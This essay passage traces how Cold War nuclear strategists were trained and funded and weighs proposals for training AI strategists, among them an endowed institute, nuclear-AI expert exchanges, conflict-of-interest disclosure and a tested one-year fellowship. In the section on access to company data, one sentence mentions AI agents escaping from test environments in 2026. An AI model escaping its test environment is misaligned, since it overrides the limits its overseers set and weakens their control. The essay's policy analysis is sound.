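When McNamara needed analysts in 1961, he could hire people who had spent a decade learning the work at RAND. By the early 1970s the best-known strategists were in their fifties and sixties, and several had left RAND. A few of their successors were protégés of a famous strategist, but many more trained through foundation-funded university centers and fellowships.

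### Albert Wohlstetter's students

Albert Wohlstetter lost his job at RAND because of his feud with Brodie, according to *The Cold War They Made*, Capshaw's review of Ron Robin's book on the Wohlstetters. He became a professor at the University of Chicago, though he had no doctorate, and supervised the dissertations of Paul Wolfowitz and Zalmay Khalilzad. Richard Perle never studied at Chicago, but he had known the Wohlstetters and their daughter since the eleventh grade. Perle became an assistant secretary of defense under Ronald Reagan. Under George W. Bush, Wolfowitz was deputy secretary of defense and Khalilzad was ambassador to Afghanistan, Iraq and the United Nations.

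The students also learned from Roberta Wohlstetter, who concluded from Pearl Harbor that no government can count on foreseeing a surprise attack, so it must prepare for what an enemy could do as well as what he will probably do. She and her husband Albert liked to cite Hamlet, on whom she had published articles, as a warning to leaders who hesitate. Robin argues that the students adopted a picture of an enemy who never changes and applied it to new enemies after the September 2001 attacks.

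They also learned how Albert Wohlstetter argued. In the summer of 1969 Wolfowitz and Perle worked in Washington for a committee that supported Safeguard, a planned system of interceptors to protect American missiles. George Rathjens, an MIT scientist who opposed Safeguard, estimated that about a quarter of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles would survive a Soviet attack without it. Wohlstetter put the figure at about 5 percent. He then persuaded the Operations Research Society of America to set up a committee to investigate whether his opponents had broken professional standards, and it largely took his side in 1971.

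Robin complains that Wohlstetter turned a debate about a weapon into a debate about his opponents' integrity and mathematics. The complaint is fair, because the arithmetic didn't settle the policy. The two estimates differed by 200 missiles, and the United States had another 656 on submarines that the Soviets couldn't find.

Robin thinks the students copied this manner along with the ideas. In a passage that Capshaw quotes, he accuses all three of making predictions with "little concern for empirical evidence". Lynn Eden, a reviewer in the roundtable by Goddard and colleagues, also thought that Wohlstetter's certainty had passed to his students, especially Wolfowitz. Robert Jervis pointed out in the same roundtable that many people who had never met the Wohlstetters held the same beliefs. A young man who already distrusted arms control also had good reason to seek out Wohlstetter as a teacher,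 so the students may have resembled him before he taught them.

The invasion of Iraq in 2003 suggests that part of Wohlstetter's method was not passed on. His basing study assumed the worst about the enemy, but it also compared the cost of each response, using assumptions that favored the alternatives to the one it recommended. In February 2003 General Eric Shinseki estimated that occupying Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers. Wolfowitz told Congress that such figures were "wildly off the mark". An analyst following the basing study would have asked whether the invasion was still worthwhile if Shinseki was right. Keeping bombers at home is a fairly cheap way to prepare for the worst, but worst-case assumptions can justify almost any policy if nobody compares its cost with the alternatives.

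The historian Andrew Bacevich makes a harsher charge in *Mr. and Mrs. Fearmonger*, published in First Things. He thinks the Wohlstetters never believed their own warnings, because in 1985 Albert called the Soviets "normally bright midgets" and said their bombers had been much less ready than the American ones. But Albert also mentioned that the Soviets had no missile silos until 1965, which he could not have known when he wrote about the balance of terror in 1958. The charge is stronger against what he taught at Chicago in the 1970s, when he could have known most of this.

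### Andrew Marshall's office

Andrew Marshall trained his successors inside the government. He joined RAND in 1949, worked briefly for Kissinger, and in October 1973 became the first director of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, a post he held until 2015. Its small staff compared American forces with those of rivals, including the habits and weaknesses of the organizations that ran them. *Casting Net Assessment* (Schutte 2015) argues that Marshall had formed most of his ideas before he entered government. An officer who joined the office in the 1990s was therefore still learning ideas that Marshall had mostly formed at RAND in the 1950s and 1960s.

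Unlike Wohlstetter, Marshall was quiet and private, and his cryptic advice earned him the nickname Yoda. Schutte, an Air Force officer who interviewed him twice, says Marshall left him to reach his own conclusions. Marshall was little known, but his influence reached as far as China. General Chen Zhou, the main author of several Chinese defense white papers, said his colleagues had translated every word Marshall wrote.

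Andrew Marshall's former colleagues at the Office of Net Assessment call themselves "St. Andrew's Prep", and Schutte describes them as a small, intensely loyal circle that protects his reputation. Their loyalty makes the training hard to judge, especially as much of the office's work is secret. The same people also wrote much of the commentary on one another. For example, *Nuclear Heuristics*, the collected writings of Albert and Roberta Wohlstetter, includes commentaries by Perle, Marshall, Rowen and Enthoven.

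An office like Marshall's also depends on the support of the secretary of defense. Marshall kept the confidence of a dozen secretaries, but in March 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed and asked for a plan to rebuild it around his own priorities.

### The Ford Foundation's centers

RAND opened a graduate school in 1970, where students took courses but still learned much of the craft by working on RAND's projects. The school taught public policy analysis in general, and many of its graduates never worked on nuclear weapons.

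The main effort to train arms control specialists began with two friends, Paul Doty and McGeorge Bundy. Doty, a Harvard chemist who had advised Eisenhower on disarmament, worried that nobody would replace the experts of the Second World War generation. Bundy, a former Harvard dean and adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, shared the worry and now ran the Ford Foundation. In 1973 the foundation set aside $4.5 million for new arms control centers, and Bundy bypassed its normal procedures to make the grants quickly. Harvard received the most money, and MIT, Cornell, Stanford and an institute in Geneva also received grants.

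Harvard's program had 21 research fellows by its second year, and more than 400 people passed through it in its first 25 years. In 1977 Ford gave it another $4 million to become a permanent center. Doty hoped to train people to deal with international issues in their professional lives, according to Mcdonough's report in the student newspaper, *$4 Million Granted To Kennedy School*. The center also published a journal, *International Security*, in which young scholars could build a reputation without a famous patron.

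In *A $4 Million Vote of Confidence*, the dean who explained the gift to Kendall was most pleased that it was an endowment, because the center would no longer need "job shop" studies for the government or "soft" annual grants. Spending 5 percent of the endowment a year would provide $200,000, enough to support ten fellows a year indefinitely at an assumed cost of $20,000 each.

The centers began through personal connections, much as RAND's hiring had, but they could include people who disagreed with one another. The chemist Franklin Long founded Cornell's program in 1970 and named it Peace Studies. Its first project was a book on the American air war in Indochina, in which physicists and political scientists who opposed the war used published sources to estimate the harm to civilians and the environment. Ford funded the program the year after the book came out, and American military academies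 later assigned the book to their students. Wohlstetter would probably not have approved of such a book from one of his own students.

### "Rude questions"

By the early 1980s the centers had not solved their recruitment problem. *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking* (Benedict, Platz and Schlater) discusses why the MacArthur Foundation entered the field. Kennette Benedict, who ran the foundation's peace and security program from 1991 to 2005, recalls that many young people had avoided the subject after Vietnam, which left the field stuck in a single way of thinking about deterrence. Jerome Wiesner, a MacArthur board member who had been Kennedy's science adviser, thought that graduate students would ask "rude questions" and force established scholars to answer them.

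MacArthur began the program in 1984 and spent $133 million on 655 recipients in its first seven years. It funded fellowships at the major universities and supported journalists, activists and independent analysts. It also funded the SSRC-MacArthur fellowships, offered through the Social Science Research Council, for doctoral and postdoctoral work on how cultural, economic and political change affects peace and security. These fellows were expected to train in a discipline or region new to them, which RAND had never required of its economists. A political scientist might learn a language, for example, and an anthropologist might study weapons.

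Nobody appears to have published a full evaluation of whether the SSRC-MacArthur fellowships widened the field. The MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* reports nearly 2,000 grants worth about $550 million and names several successful grantees, including Bonnie Jenkins, who did research at Harvard with MacArthur's support and became an under secretary of state. A list of successes leaves out people who took a fellowship and then left the field.

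Formal evaluations of such programs are rare. *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Onderco 2025) draws on more than 40 interviews with academics, activists and funders. The funders were frustrated that they hadn't changed policy but pleased to have brought in new voices. A committee of the National Academies carried out the first formal evaluation of a comparable fellowship, at the US Institute of Peace, which Congress founded in 1984. Survey respondents thought the fellows did somewhat more to inform policymakers than to advance research. Most had never recommended the fellowship to anyone, a poor sign for a program that depends on good applicants.

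The most direct evidence comes from the MacArthur Foundation's last round of grants, in which 13 organizations received $5.5 million to bring new people into the field. For the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), evaluators interviewed 68 people over 20 months and judged the organizations' progress "mixed". Some participants had published articles or found jobs. But a few grantees said that women and people of color who had recently joined were the first to leave, because of scarce funding and poor working conditions. The evaluators also found that the same people had led the field for decades.

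About half of the evaluation's interviews were with grantees, who had reason to tell their funder that its grants had worked, so their complaints are more believable than their reports of success. The evaluation didn't cover the fellowships of the 1980s. Some of the long-serving leaders may have been MacArthur fellows. If so, the program widened the field once, and its beneficiaries then left little room for anyone else.

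### When the funders left

Heginbotham, vice president of the SSRC, explained in *Rethinking International Scholarship* (1994) why the end of the Cold War threatened this training. He argued that the wish to understand the adversary had shaped both government and foundation grants for foreign studies. Once the Soviet Union was gone, funders shifted from studies of particular countries to themes such as markets and elections. He expected country knowledge to remain necessary, because the experts who rushed to advise the former communist states were failing for lack of it.

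A few years later Pasic, in *Foundations In Security*, a survey for the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, cited a finding that grants for peace and security had fallen while total giving by foundations rose. He cautioned that part of the fall might be due to changed labels, since some foundations now counted environmental protection or human rights as security. But a change of label could hurt a student who wanted to learn about missiles as much as a cut would.

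Some contraction made sense, since governments arguably needed fewer experts once there were far fewer nuclear weapons. But the funders mostly gave other reasons. Onderco reports that the Ford and W. Alton Jones foundations left in the 1990s because they saw few chances to change policy, and that Hewlett and MacArthur later left for lack of measurable progress. Foundations that judge their work by policy change or measurable progress tend to leave when relations between governments get worse, which is when expertise is most useful.

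MacArthur put about $100 million into nuclear work between 2015 and 2020, then decided it would not reach its goals in time. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* reports that the foundation announced a final round of grants in early 2021. MacArthur was the largest foundation left in the field. Of the ten established organizations it supported to the end, fewer than half found any replacement funding.

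Other sources of funding ended in 2025. The Stanton Foundation, which had paid for 15 years of fellowships in nuclear security, closed (MIT Security Studies Program, *Early Warning*, 2025), and the Pentagon ended its Minerva program, which had funded social science at universities since 2008.

*The Future of Security Studies* (Peach and Poulin, 2026) describes a December 2025 meeting of scholars where the shortage of experts was a main theme. Terrorism had drawn attention away from nuclear weapons in the 2000s, and fewer scholars could now analyze them. But when a new consortium offered grants for work on nuclear dangers, it received 500 applications and funded 12 projects with $5.4 million. Many of the applicants were probably established scholars, but the figures suggest that the field lacks paid positions more than it lacks interested people.

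The weapons laboratories had a similar problem earlier. In 1999 a commission created by Congress and led by Admiral Henry Chiles warned that many of the laboratories' most experienced staff would soon retire.

A gap in recruitment can leave a field short of experts long after recruitment resumes. Suppose a field has 300 experts, each works for 30 years, and ten join and ten retire every year. If nobody joins for ten years, 200 experts remain, all with at least ten years' experience. If recruitment then returns to ten a year, the number stays at 200 for another 20 years, because ten are still retiring each year. It then rises to 300 over the ten years when the missing recruits would have retired. The ten-year gap therefore leaves the field short for 40 years, unless someone pays to recruit faster than before.

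An endowment can cover such a gap, but only if the host keeps its promises. In 1978 Ford gave Cornell's program $500,000 for an endowment. Cornell agreed to add $250,000 and to contribute $30,000 a year, rising over time. According to the program's faculty, Cornell never paid the annual sum, although a university vice president pointed out in 1983 that it was falling short of its commitments. Ford didn't enforce the agreement.

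Some programs have lasted without a famous teacher or a large endowment. The MacArthur Foundation's *Training Scientists for the Long, Global Struggle Against Nuclear Weapons* describes one that physicists founded at Princeton in 1974 and that still trains scientists in nuclear policy. More recently, N Square, an alliance of funders and advisers, has recruited game designers, diplomats and Hollywood screenwriters to work on arms control.

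### How durable are the AI institutions?

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005, trained many of the first people to work on risks from advanced AI. It closed in April 2024, though money was not its main problem, since Open Philanthropy had promised it more than £13 million in 2018. According to the institute's closing statement, Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped it from raising funds or hiring in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. This is only the institute's side of the quarrel, but nobody disputes that the university could close it while donors were still willing to fund it.

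The Centre for the Governance of AI began as a program within the institute and became an independent nonprofit in 2021, much as RAND had done when it left Douglas Aircraft. Because it had already left, it survived the institute's closure and continued its fellowships. As an independent organization, it must raise its own money, whereas a university department can keep its permanent staff through a bad year.

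A government institution can lose its original purpose even if it keeps its staff. When the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told it to concentrate on national security risks and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. The institute continued to test models, and that September it published an evaluation of systems from the Chinese company DeepSeek. An expert on cyberattacks could therefore keep doing much the same job, while an expert on biased decisions had less reason to stay. Trainees who prepare for one agency's mandate run the risk that any election could change it.

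Short grants add to the uncertainty. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many people early in their careers, usually pays for a year or less at a time. This lets a funder try out many beginners cheaply, but a beginner who must apply for the next grant halfway through the current one has little time for anything as slow as learning a language. Few AI institutes seem to have an endowment like the one Ford gave Harvard.

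### AI systems and the work of beginners

Roberta Wohlstetter abstracted books at RAND before working through 39 volumes of congressional hearings for her study of Pearl Harbor. AI systems can now summarize a book in seconds, search the literature, check calculations and draft a policy paper, which is much of what institutes pay junior researchers to do.

Nobody appears to have measured whether institutes working on AI strategy now hire fewer beginners, so the evidence comes from other occupations. In a 2025 study of some 62 million American workers, Harvard economists Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini found that junior employment fell at companies that had adopted generative AI, relative to other companies, while senior employment kept rising. The adopters mostly hired fewer juniors rather than dismissing existing ones. AI may not be the cause, since companies that adopt it early may differ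 in other ways. A study of Danish workers by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI had almost no effect on earnings or hours through 2024. Both studies cover AI systems much weaker than those of late 2026.

If AI strategy followed the American pattern, the effect would take years to show. In the example above, a field that hired four beginners a year instead of ten would shrink from 300 experts to 120 over 30 years. Better AI might do much of the missing experts' work. But governments would still need people who can tell when an AI system's advice is wrong, especially advice about AI, and those people would need somewhere to learn the subject.

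Beginners who keep their jobs may also learn less from them. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published an experiment in 2026 in which 52 software developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming tool. Those with an AI assistant finished only slightly faster and scored 50 percent on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67 percent for those without one. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had it write the code.

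In an earlier experiment led by Hamsa Bastani, nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practiced mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better in practice than those without one, but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

Both experiments tested skills with right answers, which are easier to test than judgement about strategy. They still suggest that how a beginner uses AI matters more than whether he uses it. A supervisor could have a new analyst write his own summary of the hearings and then compare it with the AI's. The AI could have produced a summary alone in less time, so a director who depends on short grants will find the exercise hard to justify.

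## Proposals for training AI strategists

The most detailed published proposal, by Wallsten, starts with funding because a director who depends on short grants has trouble paying for slow training. He wants two or three frontier AI companies and one or two foundations to found a research institute with a $250 million endowment that they can never take back. A 5 percent payout would provide $12.5 million a year, and he expects the institute to cost $11.62 million a year.

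### Fourteen scholars and an endowment

The institute would have ten senior scholars and four postdoctoral researchers, who would choose their own questions, and 20 to 30 visitors a year, who would stay three to six months each. It would be outside the big cities, because Wallsten thinks scholars in Washington would spend their time networking. One employee would track upcoming decisions and get the relevant paper to the right official before each one. The scholars would assess each year whether the companies' safety frameworks change what the companies do. They would also model the competition among developers, write scenarios for regulators and investigate failures.

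The budget comes to about $830,000 per resident scholar, though much of it pays for visitors, workshops and administration. The institute would train only 20 postdoctoral researchers in a decade if each stayed two years.

The endowment is meant to remove the problem of stakeholder funding. Donors would have no board seats, no veto and no right to reclaim the money, so none of them could freeze the budget as the Air Force froze RAND's. Meta similarly put $280 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. But the institute's founders would still choose the first trustees, who would choose the director, who would hire the first scholars, and Wallsten expects those scholars to shape the institute for a decade or more. Perspective filtering could happen at the founding, and the endowment would then protect the result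 from correction. The founders could reduce this danger by letting bodies with no stake in AI, such as foreign academies of science, nominate most of the first trustees.

Funding may also fall short. Wallsten's model is the Santa Fe Institute, an independent center for research on complex systems, whose founders hoped for a $300 million endowment. Forty years later, it operates on $9 million to $11 million a year and often runs a deficit.

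Wallsten gives several reasons he may be wrong. Regulation could entrench the largest companies, and controlling AI might require controlling the whole digital economy. Governments might do better to adapt what already works, such as aviation safety rules, or to divide the work among several overlapping bodies. And if nobody can define the danger of AI as clearly as that of a bomb, order might have to develop piecemeal, as it did on the internet. He answers that an unnecessary institute would waste about $12 million a year, while lacking the ideas when governments need them could cost far more.

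Wallsten would revise or abandon the institute if its research hadn't informed a single decision after five years. This is a good answer to the charge of waste, but it doesn't guard against advice that is influential and wrong, as the theory of gradual pressure was in Vietnam. RAND's mistakes informed decisions too, so it would have passed this test. The reviewers should also ask whether the advice turned out to be right.

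### The files Wohlstetter needed

Wallsten argues that the scholars need no access to the companies' models, computers or training data, because their questions are about actors, incentives and institutions. He also argues that access would make them depend on the companies' goodwill. He writes that "Los Alamos built the bomb and RAND figured out how to live with it," and that Schelling and Wohlstetter did not need enriched uranium to develop deterrence theory. None of his objections concerns what the scholars wouldn't know without access.

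That is true of Schelling, whose argument about stability relied only on the general features of the weapons. Wohlstetter didn't need to know about uranium either, but he did need to know how far a B-47 could fly, what a base cost to run, how much warning it would get and how many parked aircraft one bomb would wreck. Where RAND's strategists lacked such information, as with weapons accidents, they could describe a danger in general terms but not say how often it occurred.

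Two of the institute's four products would have the same problem. Scholars can model competition and write scenarios from public information. But to judge whether a safety framework constrains a company, they need to know what the company did when a test result was inconvenient, and the published framework contains only the company's promises. To investigate a failure, they need the logs. When AI agents escaped from test environments in 2026, outsiders had to rely largely on the companies' own reports. Without better access, the institute would have to build what Wallsten calls "shared facts" from the accounts of the companies it was investigating.

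Wallsten is right to worry about goodwill, so a better remedy is access that a company can't withdraw as a punishment. The SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside AI companies, could provide this access if the evaluators were allowed to share their findings with scholars. Until then, the institute could reserve some visiting places for people who have run AI systems. Five such visitors a year, at the $50,000 to $75,000 Wallsten allows for each, would cost at most $375,000, or about 3 percent of the budget.

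### Exchanging nuclear and AI experts

Other proposals would bring together people who already have jobs. In *From nuclear stability to AI safety* (2025), a commentary for the European Leadership Network, Andrew Jones proposes that nuclear policy experts help AI companies improve their safety frameworks. He would invite company staff to policy workshops and to unofficial diplomacy, in which outside experts from rival countries meet, sometimes with officials attending privately. Jones does not estimate the cost, but adding guests to existing meetings costs little more than their travel. His plan would also use some of the experience that nuclear policy has been losing since its funders left.

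Jones concedes that AI is not under state control and that there are no reliable ways to check compliance. But he is too confident that nuclear governance prevented further use of the weapons, since nobody knows how much was luck. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives a better idea of what nuclear experts have to offer. She points out that governments adopted the controls they could agree on, not the most foolproof ones, and that they had to negotiate where peaceful use of nuclear technology ended. A nuclear expert can therefore teach AI strategists how such bargaining goes, but shouldn't expect to give them a finished treaty. The organizers should also invite arms controllers as well as deterrence specialists, or they will draw on only the narrower of the two nuclear communities and adopt its vocabulary.

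An exchange of this kind began in 2026, mostly in the opposite direction. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator* (2026) describes a program that teaches nuclear practitioners about AI while they keep their jobs. It runs from March to December and includes five days with AI developers in the San Francisco Bay Area, monthly online seminars and small-group work on policy tools. The Carnegie Corporation of New York gave $400,000, or about $15,000 for each of the 26 participants.

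*Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) lists the participants, who were chosen from more than 100 applicants. Eighteen of them work for the American government, its armed forces, or its nuclear weapons laboratories and plants. The organizers chose people partly for their closeness to decisions, so what they learn can quickly affect policy. This criterion leaves few places for people who doubt the policy, although one participant comes from the Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticizes it. A week among developers will also teach the participants more easily about what AI systems can do than about how they fail in daily use.

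The MATS page *Matthew Gentzel* describes research projects under a mentor who makes grants on nuclear weapons policy. The topics include strategic stability and how to search for blind spots in work on catastrophic risks.

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) want AI researchers to learn how arms controllers think about agreements, strategic stability, verification and deterrence, and then to lead research on limiting military AI. They don't estimate what this would cost. Their best example of what technical people can contribute comes from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Inspectors do not yet have an instrument that can show that an AI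 model won't escalate a crisis. Fujimoto and Benz propose to study whether limits on computing power would reduce particular military risks, because inspectors might be able to check computing power.

This would address a communication failure in the nuclear case, where Sandia's engineers knew a good deal about how weapons failed but strategists seldom heard from them. Fujimoto and Benz themselves raise the most serious difficulty, which is verification. Governments have negotiated for decades without agreeing on a way to verify the Biological Weapons Convention, because private firms and laboratories everywhere do the relevant research, and most of it also serves medicine. Limits on military AI will probably be even harder to verify, since software is easier to hide than a laboratory. Fujimoto and Benz reply that this makes the risks more urgent, which is a reason to try but doesn't make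 success more likely. Even so, researchers who understood verification could warn governments against agreeing to limits that nobody can check.

Both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a Department of Energy laboratory that does this kind of research, so Wilson's suspicion of experts who recommend more research applies to them too. The paper names their employer, which lets readers weigh that suspicion.

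### Disclosure

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, found that such openness is far from universal in research on technology companies. Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people whom the company has funded, but a search found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledge its money. These figures don't give a rate of concealment, because one counts people and the other counts papers. Several authors also reported company funding and then declared no competing interests, which is more telling.

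Bak-Coleman and colleagues want journals to ask about conflicts of interest several times during publication, retract papers whose authors hide them, and share a database of declared interests. They reject a complete separation from industry, because companies hold data that researchers need.

AI strategy institutes could disclose conflicts of interest using the questions in GUIDE-LLM, a reporting checklist for researchers who use language models, and add one about the shares their donors hold. The checklist covers funding, free computing, shares, past and present jobs, and relatives who work for a company with an interest in these models. Researchers must disclose a connection whether or not they think it affected their research. The answers can be very detailed. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), one author reported a job at a bank, and another reported a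 Swiss grant that had paid for about $70 of access to models.

Such a rule would have to cover all sides. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* reports that members of a California child safety coalition were startled to learn that OpenAI was funding it. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that Public First Action, which wants AI companies to be more open, has passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to campaign groups. Nuclear experts also have new interests to declare. *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits for its models, to 14 projects, including one at the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

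Disclosure is easy, but it does little about perspective filtering. If one foundation supports most of the institutes, they can all declare its funding honestly and still depend on it. An institute can do more by capping any one donor's share at, say, a quarter of its budget, though it may then have to turn down money it badly needs.

### Measures that follow from the nuclear record

The measures that follow come from the nuclear evidence rather than from a published plan, so they have even less testing behind them.

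RAND's analysts faced fierce criticism from colleagues, but Green had to attack their work from outside. An institute could pay two outsiders who reject its premises to read drafts and the data behind them, and publish their replies with the finished report. If each worked a quarter of the year at the $250,000 a year Wallsten budgets for a typical senior scholar, the pair would cost $125,000. He also budgets $300,000 for audits, outside review and the board, and he wants reviewers who have no stake in the institute's survival or in getting the next contract. The critics should therefore serve only once, and someone outside the institute should choose them. They may also stop asking some of their best questions as they learn the institute's vocabulary, which is another reason to replace them every year.

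Cold War strategists who did not know the accident record needed to spend time where accidents happened. An AI strategist could spend several months with the people who run a company's models or respond to its alarms, or with a government testing body. The usual posting is to a political office. The American Nuclear Society's *ANS names 2027 Congressional Fellows* (2026), for example, announces two specialists who will spend a year in Congress, among the nearly 30 scientists and engineers who do so annually. Such a posting teaches fellows how laws are made, but not how a test computer came to have an internet connection. Companies will worry about their secrets, and a fellow who hopes to be hired may avoid criticizing the company. A contract could protect passwords, customer data and unreleased designs while leaving the fellow free to criticize.

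A one-year course is too short to correct ignorance of the adversary by teaching the language. The State Department's language school allows about 88 weeks of full-time classes for a diplomat to reach a professional level in Chinese. Recruiting people who already read Chinese is faster. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* includes Calvin Duff, a former British vice consul in Hong Kong who trained for two years in Cantonese and written Chinese and has studied how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on advanced AI. He has also built neural networks at a NASA research center, and few people have both backgrounds.

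A China specialist needs to know which officials matter as well as what they write. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both the United States and China, the people who know most about testing models often lack authority, and those with authority can't evaluate the models. An American who knows about this problem only in his own government may take a Chinese ministry's silence for a refusal when the ministry has nobody able to answer.

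American officials planned the Vietnam War with hardly anyone who knew the country, which is a reason for AI strategy programs to recruit beyond the United States and Britain. The accelerator for nuclear practitioners accepted applicants from anywhere but preferred those from the United States and its allies and partners. Wallsten leaves open whether his institute should start from one country's point of view, and notes that India and the members of the African Union have their own interests. A program could reserve a third of its places for people from countries without a frontier AI company. Most of them couldn't work at the Pentagon afterwards, but they could advise governments that have few AI strategists.

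### What each gain costs

Openness conflicts with access, because a strategist inside a company learns things he can't publish, while one outside can publish but knows less. Access can also mislead if the company controls it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a study of the 2020 American election that Meta ran with academics, in which Meta had to approve every experiment. During the study Meta also took 63 temporary measures that reduced the amount of harmful content, and the academic papers didn't mention them when they appeared. The independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission." Anyone posted to a company should therefore ask for a list of what the company has put off limits, and publish it with his conclusions.

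Drawing on people and ideas from outside AI safety takes time. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes the independent researcher Alex Altair, who found it "just so much easier" to take someone he knew when choosing people for a new team. The article also reports that people in the field often avoid academic journals and conferences because even the fastest take about three months. The criticism does not come from a rival, since Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of the field.

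An open competition can take a lot of work to run, as the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* suggests. Reading 3,700 applications for 20 minutes each would take one person about 31 forty-hour weeks. Older recruits also need more help. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 13 people with an average of 15 years in other professions, who called entering the field the most complicated career change they had made. RAND avoided these delays by hiring friends, some of them excellent. A strategist who expects dangerous AI within two years has the most reason to hire that way, but would also have the least time to find out if he and his friends were all making the same mistake.

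Analysts outside government are more independent but have less influence. Wallsten's remote institute would be hard to pressure, but Hitch had far more effect as comptroller than he could have had at RAND in Santa Monica, though he lost the freedom to criticize his employer in public. An analyst could do both kinds of work by spending three years at an institute and two in government, then returning, provided that someone keeps a job open. RAND's analysts moved back and forth, which kept them informed but gave them reason not to offend the officials who might hire them next.

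### A one-year program

Twenty fellows is few enough for everyone to know one another and enough to form four teams of different disciplines. Each part of the program below addresses a specific failure of Cold War nuclear strategy.

| Months | What fellows do | Failure it answers | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write down ten questions about AI in plain English | Cohn found that she could no longer ask her own questions | In month 12 an outsider checks that the fellow has answered each question or explained why it no longer matters |
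| 1–3 | Study one policy choice as a team | Paxson's team maximized the wrong quantity | Another team reproduces the main figures, and the study states how far each key assumption must shift to reverse the advice |
| 4–6 | Work with people who run or test AI systems | Strategists didn't know the accident record | Fellows find the causes of real incidents, before and after the posting |
| 1–12 | Work with specialists who read Chinese | Analysts expected the Soviet Union to build what America would | Fellows forecast what named Chinese institutions will do |
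| 7 | Play a long crisis game | Officials saw bombing fail in the Sigma games and bombed anyway | Two months later, officials grade fellows' advice on a new crisis without knowing who wrote it |
| 8–12 | Write a paper that two paid critics attack | Strategists questioned their critics' temperament | A referee counts the objections that the author answered, conceded or ignored |

The selectors would choose 40 applicants who meet the standard, draw lots for the 20 places, and pay the other 20 a small fee to take the same tests. The lottery would reduce favoritism, because a selector could help a friend get onto the list but could not influence the draw. It would also allow a comparison between the people admitted and similar applicants who were not, which neither RAND nor the AI fellowships made. Any lasting difference between the two groups would come from the program or from chance.

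The organizers would need several years of results to rule out chance. Suppose scores on the crisis advice typically vary by 10 points between people. With 20 people in each group, the organizers would probably miss any difference smaller than about nine points. Three years of fellows, 60 in each group, would lower that threshold to about five points.

In the incident test, each fellow gets the records of a past incident with the investigators' conclusions removed and tries to say what went wrong. The score is the share of the investigators' causes that the fellow names, so naming two out of five scores 40 percent. Each fellow takes the test before the posting and again afterward, with a different incident of about the same difficulty. The 20 people who lost the lottery also take both tests, which shows how much people improve just from having tried it once.

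For the forecasts, each fellow gives the probability of an event, for example that a ministry will publish a certain rule within six months. The score is the squared difference between that probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A fellow who says 80 percent scores 0.04 if the rule appears and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always saying 50 percent scores 0.25, while saying 70 percent for ten events, of which seven happen, averages 0.21. Because that difference is small, the fellows need dozens of questions. The organizers should also score the simple prediction that nothing will change, which is often hard to beat.

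RAND offered its year-long nuclear fellows between $65,000 and $135,000 each (RAND's *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows Program* (2025)). At the midpoint of $100,000, plus a quarter for benefits, 20 fellows would cost $2.5 million. Five staff might cost $800,000, the critics, graders and Chinese specialists $300,000, and travel, offices and games $400,000. The total is $4 million a year, or $200,000 for each fellow. That is about a third of the budget for Wallsten's institute and 13 times the cost per person of the accelerator for nuclear practitioners. Ploughshares' fellowship is a cheaper model that combines online coaching, a four-day meeting and a final project (Ploughshares' *2026 Nuclear Futures Fellows Application Guidelines* (2026)). It would suit people who can't leave their jobs, but it has no time for a posting.

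Before the draw, the organizers should also ask all 40 finalists how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, and three years later ask which of them still work in the field. If those who doubted the danger left faster than the rest in one year's group, it could be chance, but the same result in three successive groups would be good evidence that employers and funders were filtering out doubters. The program could then give doubters longer fellowships, which would cost $200,000 a year each.
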